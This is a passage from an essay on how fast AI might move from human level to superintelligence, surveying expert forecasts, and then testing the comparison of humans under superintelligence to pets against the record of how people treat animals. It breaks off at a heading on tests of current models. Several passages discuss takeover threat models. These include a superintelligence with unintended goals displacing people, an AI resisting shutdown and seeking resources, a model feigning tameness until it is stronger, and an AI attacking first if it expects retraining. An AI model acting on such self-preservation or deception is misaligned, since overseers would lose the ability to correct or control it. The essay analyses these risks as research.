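Forecasting is an intermediate case, because events eventually show who was right, but often only after weeks or months. AI is level with the best human forecasters, not far above them. Designing new tests of AI systems has no automatic check, and METR found nothing useful in the models' attempts at it. These few cases fit the view that how quickly machines pass from human level to far above it depends on how easily their work can be checked, but they cannot prove it, because the fields differ in many other ways.

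The histories are also a biased sample, because people write them about fields where machines have overtaken humans and leave out fields where progress stalled at or below human level.

The recent cases are more relevant to AGI than the older ones because the systems behind the forecasting and mathematics results are general language models, or teams of them, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. De Neufville cited AI's success with open mathematical problems as a reason to take it seriously as a forecaster. The growth models, with their narrow and broad capabilities, leave open whether ability transfers between fields in this way, and the transfer is far from complete. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026, when AI was months away from solving Navier–Stokes, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the children's video game Pokémon Red for the first time, and needed about 112,000 steps.

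### Why AGI and superintelligence may not come in sequence

With abilities this uneven, AI can be far above human level in many fields before it reaches human level in nearly all of them, so it is misleading to picture it reaching human level first and only then moving toward superintelligence. Suppose ten fields make up all intellectual work, AI reaches human level in one more field each year, and it takes another two years in each to get far above that level. If "nearly all" means nine fields, AGI arrives in year nine, when AI is already far above people in seven fields, and superintelligence arrives in year 11.

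The two-year gap in this example is just the time the late fields take. If the last two took ten years each, superintelligence would come in year 19, even though AI would have been superhuman at most things for a decade. Many of the effects people expect from superintelligence, good and bad, could arrive during that decade or before AGI.

The order in which machines surpass people in different fields therefore matters as much as the average speed. If they surpass people at AI research early, they could speed up progress in the remaining fields. On present evidence, the last fields will be those where feedback is slow or disputed, such as diplomacy or running a hospital. A diplomat cannot replay a negotiation a million times, and may wait years to learn whether a concession was wise.

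## What researchers and forecasters expect

Expert forecasts of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence range from months to decades. Forecasters can use any evidence, including what they have seen in their own work, but they have no earlier case to learn from.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In the largest survey on this question, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The survey covered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of machines reaching that level, and 60% within 30 years. If the yearly chance stays constant between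 those dates, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 22 years.

This forecast is surprisingly slow, because machines that beat every worker at every task are already well past AGI as defined here. The same researchers were more open to an intelligence explosion when they saw the argument for it. Grace and colleagues described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct.

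The medians on all these questions were the same as in a 2016 survey, except that the 60% had been 50%. Respondents' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive changed much more. The year by which they gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone. ChatGPT came out between those surveys, so it may have convinced researchers that human-level AI was closer without changing their views on what would follow.

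Wording had an even larger effect on the dates. Some respondents were given years and estimated the probability of human-level AI by then, and their 50% date was 34 years away. Others were given probabilities and estimated the years, and their 50% date was 17 years away. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The answers about what happens after human-level AI could be just as sensitive to wording.

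AI Impacts has carried out a later wave of its survey, but the 2023 results still appear to be the latest published. In July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that the 2024 results "should be out soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can favour this without expecting superintelligence soon.

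### Inside and outside the companies

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. They found seven through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other firms or nonprofits.

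Only two researchers in the study clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Someone can consider an intelligence explosion a severe risk and still think it unlikely, and the study does not count how many researchers expected one.

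Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Eleven interviewees mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student added that models learn what is typical in their data, whereas the most valuable ideas are rare exceptions.

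The two groups also had different experiences. One former company researcher had watched sceptical arguments fail year after year. Academics work in a field with a long history of broken promises, and one said that raising the subject could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies, which have a financial reason to exaggerate it. Company staff may know more, or the companies may have hired people who already agreed with them, and it is not possible to distinguish between these explanations from 25 interviews. The proportions also do not apply to AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues deliberately sought a variety of views.

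### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, now expects AI to advance very quickly from automating AI research to something close to superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen on that schedule, they will be less than a year apart.

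METR's study of Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the yearly rise in Anthropic's scores went from about 15 points to about 29, so METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of that increase, in which case AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, by Kokotajlo, had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%.

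The result is sensitive to METR's guess. If AI accounted for only 40% of the increase, its effect would be about 1.4 times.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
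| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does with little supervision | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software explosion happens | some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but they are not six independent pieces of evidence. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic over the same short period, and Davidson's model assumes the explosion that is in dispute. The full model gives the earliest date, which comes from the few runs left after the group discarded the rest for failing to predict November 2026. Discarding them is sensible if the model's structure was right and only its settings were wrong. But the failure of so many runs is also a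 reason to doubt the structure, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish what had gone wrong.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines in November. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel now expects superhuman AI in about 2028 instead of 2031. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster progress.

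### Forecasters who expect a slower course

A panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave much later dates in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

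After accounting for the 80%, the expert panel's forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The AI Futures Project gives a similar chance of reaching a more demanding milestone before 2028. The panel's conditions about cost and agreement may explain part of this gap, and the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 20 years.

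Some sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that this will lead to an explosion. Naam argues against a fast takeoff in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Naam's comparison of test scores with companies' internal figures suggested that real research is much harder for AI than tests are. Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil, who doubted that a software explosion would get far, has argued for a wait of several decades. Rising benchmark scores alone would not prove these sceptics wrong, because they doubt that high scores will bring equally large changes outside the tests.

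METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study of this disagreement. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become about three times as fast before 2029. The study defined this as effective compute growing as much in two years as it did from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

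The gap between the experts and superforecasters nearly closed when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Assuming that AI had beaten people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected it. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

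The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought rapid progress would mean AGI, and that AGI would mean enormous change. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether rapid progress would mean AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent AGI from causing enormous change.

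Participants in the pilot differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so the medians would probably change with another 18 people. But a similar gap appeared in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people. Those worried about AI gave a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after discussion.

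### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the step from AGI to superintelligence. The forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970, like the AI Futures Project's, predicted human-level AI followed by superintelligence. Only the 1970 forecast's dates for human-level AI have been tested, and they were wrong.

More recent errors have mostly been in the other direction:

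- In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, among the few tasks that would probably take AI more than ten years. AI solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, less than three years later.
- In late 2025, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.
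- In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A model was already at 3.1 hours before the survey ended.
- One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 suggested that AI might reach 40-hour tasks after five doublings of four months each, which means spring 2027. On METR's newer tasks, it got there by November 2026.

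These are good reasons to expect AI to do better on benchmarks than the typical expert predicts, but weaker reasons to expect a fast step to superintelligence. A forecaster can be too cautious about benchmarks and still be right that running a hospital is much harder to automate. Epoch AI compared predictions of AI progress in 2025 from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, so their accuracy over one year did not show whose long-range view was better.

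The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly. The large shift to 2027 came three months later. They deserve credit for publishing their errors and changing their minds, but dates that move this much within a year could move again in either direction after the next few models.

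The choice of participants also affects the results. People who have thought a lot about an intelligence explosion are more likely to agree to an interview about one, and forecasting groups interested in AI may have joined the field because they expected AI to be important. Superforecasters avoid some of this problem, but they earned their reputation by forecasting current events. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that this skill may not carry over to radically new events decades away.

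*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) explains that the institute's experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. In 2025, the institute reported their answer, 23%, as the chance of that scenario happening. But someone who was sure that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report.

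The November forecasts deserve less weight than their number suggests, since many forecasters were reacting to the same METR report. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with different information and incentives. Most of the academics and company researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed accepted that recursive self-improvement was possible. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, think that an intelligence explosion is possible and urge governments to prepare for one. Researchers do not agree on how likely an explosion is or how long it would take, so it is unreasonable to rule out superintelligence within months of AGI, or to plan as though that were certain.

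## The pet comparison and the record of how people treat animals

Whether superintelligence follows AGI within months or decades would not determine how it treats people. Writers have compared humans living under machines to domestic animals since 1863, but they have meant different things by the comparison, and only some found it reassuring.

### Butler, Shannon, Wozniak and Musk

In June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, then a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals, driven by usefulness to people instead of natural selection. He wrote that people would become the inferior race in the course of ages. Man would then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off than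 in his wild state.

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, as farmers look after livestock, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their successors. This protection would last until machines could reproduce without human help, which Butler thought was a very long way off. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately, but it is partly satire, so it is hard to know how much of it Butler believed. In Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a scholar repeats the argument and says that many people seem willing to accept such a "dishonourable" future.

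A popular quotation attributed to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicts that we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, then adds "I'm rooting for the machines". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* printed it in August 2026, but it does not appear in that form in the original interview, Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987). Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him. He made the remark about dogs later, when Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot.

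Joined together, Shannon's two answers sound as if he was taking sides in a struggle for power, but one was about ability and the other about friendship. He thought machines might do almost everything better than people within a century or so. Yet he doubted that they "would take over", according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*.

Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak told a technology conference in Texas in June 2015 that robots would one day treat people like dogs, and that this would be good for humans (Fortune, 2015). He had earlier warned that robots would get rid of slow humans. IBTimes UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* reports that he changed his mind because smarter machines will "realise they need us". The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* reports a different reason, that machines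 will want to keep people as part of nature. A machine that needed people would keep them as workers, like Butler's horses, and one that valued nature might leave them in a reserve, so neither is a reason to keep people as pets.

Elon Musk has compared people to a superintelligence's pets for more than a decade, and he treats that outcome as close to the best case. In StarTalk's 2015 *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he said people would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky", the same condition that *Life* had attributed to Minsky. He then warned that a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness might kill unhappy people and inject the rest with dopamine and serotonin. Trusted Reviews reported that in 2016 he called being a house cat the "benign situation" and proposed brain implants as a way for people to keep up. In an interview with Axios, he pointed out that when humans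 became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the other primates into very small habitats.

Musk gave his fullest argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said it would be foolish to assume that people could control AI once machine intelligence was a million times greater than biological intelligence. He hoped to build AI that wants to understand the universe. Such an AI, he argued, would find humanity's future more interesting than a planet of rocks, and would gain very few extra robots by eliminating people. Patel pointed out that humans are curious but are not expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them.

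Patel also objected that an AI might turn the same matter into something more interesting than humans. Even if Musk is right that humans are more interesting than rocks, an AI's curiosity would protect them only weakly. A curious AI might need only a small population, and it might harm the people it studied, just as scientists curious about mice dissect them.

### Russell's gorilla

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares humanity to a wild animal instead of a pet. His "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep power over machines more intelligent than themselves, given that gorillas have none over humans. According to Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human line around ten million years ago. Humans and gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes, but what happens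 to gorillas now depends largely on people. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees and other species survive "only because we deign to allow it".

Gorillas have had no say in how people treat them, and their fate has varied. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from about 620 in 1989 to more than 1,000 now, thanks to armed rangers, vets and tourists who pay $1,500 each for a visit in Rwanda. The much more numerous western lowland gorillas have been declining because of hunting, Ebola and the loss of forest. Mountain gorillas did better because they had admirers with money and a habitat small enough to guard, not because people set out to help one kind and harm the other.

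### Intelligence, power and affection

The pet comparison implies that superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people, have power over them that they could not take back, and be fond of them. Existing relationships combine these features in different ways.

| Relationship | Large gap in intelligence | One-sided power | Affection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and pet dogs | Yes | Yes | Usually |
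| People and farmed chickens | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| People and wild gorillas | Yes | Yes | From some people |
| People and city rats | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Parents and babies | Yes | Partly | Usually |

People have tried for centuries to get rid of city rats and failed, which shows that greater intelligence is not enough for control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that human control over other species still has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. A single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes largely from groups, accumulated culture and technology. This is less reassuring than it might be, because AI systems can also form groups and create technology.

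A machine that scores far above humans can also have a weakness that the score doesn't show. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) describes Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. His research group found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. But a machine doesn't have to be better at everything to have power over people. As Russell told Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans, but that doesn't help them control us.

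Babies are a more hopeful exception. They get much of what they need from far more intelligent adults because evolution made parents care about them. For this reason, Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2025 that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instincts. But parents have those instincts before a baby arrives, while a superintelligence would have them only if its developers managed to instill them.

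Power doesn't imply affection. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued in *Dominance and Affection* (1984) that power produces pets when it is combined with affection and victims when it is not. Knowing where people's affection for animals comes from helps in judging whether machines would feel any for people.

### Why people keep pets

One theory is that affection for pets is a side effect of parental instincts, which humans evolved because their children are helpless for years. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued in 1943 that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to care for a baby, and that young animals with these features have the same effect. In *Why do people love their pets?* (1997), the psychologist John Archer compared pets to cuckoos, whose chicks get other birds to feed them.

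Another theory is that people keep pets for companionship. James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, argues that pets provide emotional support much as friends and relatives do. This fits how lonely people talk about their dogs, but studies of whether pets make their owners healthier or happier have had mixed results. The biologist Edward O. Wilson suggested a broader cause, an inborn attraction to other living things, which he called biophilia.

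How people treat animals also depends on culture. The anthropologists Peter Gray and Sharon Young compared 60 societies and found that most had dogs, but fewer than half treated them as pets. The psychologist Harold Herzog argues that pet-keeping spreads largely by imitation, and points to dog breeds that became popular and then fell out of fashion, as first names do. In parts of the Amazon, hunters kill monkeys for food and bring home their young, which the hunters' families raise tenderly.

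Most of these causes would not apply to a machine. A superintelligence would have no helpless children, no evolutionary history among plants and animals, and no need for human company if it could talk to other machines. Intelligence alone does not seem to produce pet-keeping, since chimpanzees and dolphins are intelligent and social but do not regularly keep other species as pets.

Language models might still acquire something like this affection by imitation, even without the instincts behind it, because they learn from human writing, which is full of affection for animals and people. But human writing also treats animals as food, and models could learn that attitude too.

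### How owners change their animals

People can love an animal and still change it. They have lived with dogs for at least 15,000 years, and dogs' brains are now about a quarter smaller than those of wolves of the same weight. Dogs also have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which wolves mostly lack. Raising it makes their eyes look larger and sadder, and people may have favoured dogs that could do this.

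Such changes can happen quickly. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia in which only the tamest foxes could breed. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut, 18% of the pups in the tenth generation were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters like dogs. The foxes came from fur farms, where people had probably already selected somewhat for tameness, so they weren't truly wild to begin with.

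Breeding for appearance has often harmed pets. Bulldogs have such large heads and narrow hips that vets deliver more than 80% of their litters by caesarean section. A British study in 2022 put their life expectancy at 7.4 years, compared with 11.2 for dogs in general. Most owners love their bulldogs, but the features they find appealing partly cause the dogs' poor health.

Breeding animals for food has gone further. In a 2014 study, the poultry scientist Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised three strains of chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds of a 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kg and birds of a 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kg. The modern birds supply more meat, but many have trouble walking.

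The pet comparison leaves out this part of the record. A superintelligence that liked people might still prefer them calmer, fewer in number or easier to please. The StarTalk interview discussed machines that would keep docile humans and get rid of violent ones. Musk's dopamine example is more extreme because its machine pursues human happiness and disregards everything else people want.

### Few animals are pets

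Pets are a small minority of the animals under human power. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated how much all the world's mammals weigh:

| Group | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 million tonnes | 58% |
| Humans | 390 million tonnes | 36% |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 million tonnes | 4% |
| Wild land mammals | 20 million tonnes | 2% |

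The world's dogs weigh about 20 million tonnes, as much as all wild land mammals, and its cats weigh about 2 million. Dogs and cats make up roughly 2% of the weight of all mammals, and many have no owner.

People farm far more animals than they keep as pets. Market researchers estimated in 2018 that people kept about 470 million dogs and 370 million cats as pets. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, or about 30 for every pet dog or cat. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens a few weeks old. Even pets are not always safe; one animal charity estimated that American shelters put down about 920,000 dogs and cats in 2019.

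Many other animals lost their habitat or their lives to people who had no particular interest in them. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018) estimated that the combined mass of wild land mammals was once about seven times what it is now. Hunters killed many of the largest species in prehistoric times, and farming now takes up almost half of the world's habitable land. Farmers who clear a forest generally want the land and harm the animals as a side effect.

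These proportions show that power over a species usually leads to something other than affection, even among humans, whose instincts lead them to keep pets. They don't give the odds of how a superintelligence would treat people, because it would not pick an animal at random and copy how humans treat it, and people differ from chickens in ways that might matter to it.

As people have become richer and more knowledgeable, they have come to treat animals better in some ways, which gives some support to the idea that a superintelligence might be kinder still. Many countries have banned blood sports and the worst cages for hens, and people spend between 0.1% and 0.2% of the world's income on protecting nature. But the harm has grown along with moral concern. People kill more than ten times as many chickens a year as they did in 1961, because more people can now afford meat.

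### What happened to horses

The horse is a good test of Butler's view that dependence leads to kindness, because horses were essential in 1863 but later were not. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but at first they increased the number of horses cities needed, because horses still had to take goods and passengers to and from the stations.

People did not always treat horses kindly, even when they needed them. In *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007), the transport researcher Eric Morris reports that the average streetcar horse lived for barely two years once it started work. New York removed 15,000 dead horses from its streets in 1880. An owner who depends on horses can still work each one to death if replacements are cheap.

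Unlike the railways, engines that could do the horses' own jobs replaced them. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 26.7 million in 1918, then fell to 14.5 million by 1940 and 3.1 million by 1960, a drop of 88%, or about 5% a year. Most of the decline happened because owners stopped breeding horses, but many animals also went to slaughter. From the 1920s, companies canned meat from some of these unneeded horses as food for pet dogs.

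The economist Gregory Clark explains in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage no longer covered the cost of their feed. Feeding horses and mules took about a quarter of American cropland in the 1910s, and farmers who bought a tractor could use that land to grow food for sale.

The number of horses in the United States has partly recovered. The American Horse Council counted about 6.6 million in 2023, most of them used for riding, shows and racing. Many live better than the horses that pulled streetcars, and their owners are often devoted to them. Horses became more like pets after they stopped being useful, but there are far fewer of them. There is now one horse for about every 50 Americans, compared with one horse or mule for every four in 1918.

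### When machines no longer need human work

Even if AI can do the research, machines still need people to mine metals, build chip factories and keep power stations running. The protection Butler described would therefore outlast the automation of AI research and end when robots could build and maintain everything needed to make more robots. Forethought expects chip production to be the last of its three feedback loops that AI takes over, so people might keep some power for years after superintelligence arrived. A superintelligence that expected to stop needing people could cooperate with them until then.

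The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that machines could replace human labour as they had replaced horses. Other economists answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 1,000 units of research or inspect 100 machines, while a person can do one unit of research or inspect one machine. The AI gives up ten units of research for each machine it inspects, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the AI gives the person five units of research in exchange for an inspection.

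Under this principle, people would have something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on. If the land and energy that support one person for an hour could instead run another AI, then by keeping the person, the AI would give up 1,000 units of research to save ten. It would gain more by replacing the person, as farmers did by replacing their horses. Trade protects people only while they own the resources they live on, or while someone else wants them to survive.

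Unlike horses, people currently own those resources. They hold land, shares and votes, and could live on rents and taxes if their work became worthless. This ownership would last only if the machines respected it or people could still enforce it.

### How people differ from pets

The best reason to doubt the comparison is that humans build and train AI, whereas dogs did not create their owners. People could in principle build systems that want to serve them or that accept correction. At present, people are in the position of the breeder. They keep the versions of a model that behave well and discard or retrain the others, as Belyaev did with his foxes. Carlsmith similarly points out that humans can control many parts of the process that creates AI.

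The reply is that choosing how a system behaves is different from choosing what it wants. Russell told the Senate that language models may be forming objectives of their own and that nobody knows how to find out what those objectives are. A fox would gain little by pretending to be tame, because it could not plan for a time when it was stronger than the experimenter, but a very capable AI could. Breeders also had many generations to correct their mistakes, and the animals were always in their power. Whether training can produce real care for people is an empirical question, and current systems provide only part of the evidence.

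Another difference is that AI did not evolve in competition with humans. Russell quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argue that machines will have no instinct to dominate unless people build one in. Russell answers that even without such an instinct, a machine will try to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its objective if it is off, and will seek resources, because they help with almost any objective. Pinker and LeCun are right that there is no reason to expect hatred or a love of power for its own sake. But their argument is also a reason to doubt that AI would feel affection for people, since the parental instincts behind pet-keeping evolved too.

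Unlike pets, people can also speak, bargain and hold legal rights. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace points out that ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning small spaces or spotting leaks. The main reason they don't is that people can't explain the job to them or agree on terms. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the gap in intelligence need not prevent trade.

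Communication makes an agreement possible, but the stronger side may still break it. The United States ratified more than 370 treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them once it had the power to do so, even though both sides were human and could bargain with each other. A machine might also find ways to do the ants' jobs without ants. Legal arrangements would help most if people set them up and tested them while they could still enforce them.

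### The case that a superintelligence would not keep us

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reject the hope that people would become pets. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies grow AI systems through training and do not choose exactly what the systems want. Evolution similarly shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and they ended up inventing sweeteners with no calories.
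2. A superintelligence would therefore probably have strange goals that people did not intend.
3. Living, free humans would rarely be the most efficient means to such goals. Machines would be better workers, and even an AI that wanted something like a pet could design one it liked more than people.
4. It would not leave people alone, because it could use their land and energy, and because they might build a rival superintelligence.

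The third step is the strongest objection to the pet comparison. People who wanted companions bred wolves into pugs, and if they could have designed an animal from scratch, they might never have used wolves at all. The first step is much more open to dispute. Today's training produces systems that mostly do what people ask, and the argument works only if their remaining faults become decisive as they grow more capable.

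A common reply is that keeping people would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output, so a superintelligence with the resources of the solar system could easily spare that sunlight. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answers that having plenty is not a reason to give any of it away. He says that the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77, the same fraction of his wealth.

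Paul Christiano has argued in reply to Soares that a tiny amount of concern for people might be enough to spare them, and that AI systems trained on human data could well have it. The human record partly supports him. The share of income that people spend on protecting nature is at least two million times as large as the share of the sun's light that Earth needs. Yet many species disappear because they live on land that people want. A superintelligence would begin on Earth, among the existing mines, factories and power stations, so people would be most in its way at the start, before it had the rest of the solar system. And a superintelligence with a faint liking for people might satisfy it with something very unlike the lives people want, as the bulldog's history suggests.

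### Indifference or mutual benefit

A machine would be cruel to people or care for them only if its goals were about people, but it could ignore them or make a deal that serves both sides without such goals. If most possible goals have nothing to do with people, indifference or mutual benefit is more likely than cruelty or care. The way people treat animals fits this argument. Few people hate chickens or gorillas, and most of the harm people do to animals comes from wanting cheap meat or more land. Most of the good treatment goes to animals that people find useful or appealing.

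A superintelligence that wanted more electricity and was indifferent to people could do as much damage as one that hated them. It would be less likely to treat people the way factory farms treat animals, because farms exist only as long as animals supply something their owners can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Once machines could do all human work better, people would be more like wild animals on valuable land than like livestock.

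Mutual benefit is more likely while each side can still help or harm the other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. Without such rights, an AI that expects people to switch it off or retrain it has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to switch it off sooner. These rights would give both sides something to lose from a conflict. The proposal is most convincing for systems at about human level, because a superintelligence that could take what it wanted would have less reason to trade for it. Still, other AI systems of similar power might want contracts and property to remain secure, and people could benefit from that.

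The argument that most possible goals ignore people has a weakness, because companies do not pick an AI's goals at random. They train AI on human writing and reward it for being useful to people, so its goals will probably refer to people in some way, even if training goes wrong. This makes AI more likely to care about people than the record of how people treat wild animals suggests, but also more likely to care in distorted ways, such as pleasing people, managing them or keeping them happy in ways they would not have chosen.

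## Tests of how present AI systems value people

The pet comparison holds only if a superintelligence would be fond of people. The closest evidence comes from experiments on today's language models. These models are much less capable than a superintelligence would be, and their motives could change with greater ability or different training. The experiments can still show whether current training produces anything like care, and how steady it is.

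### Forced choices

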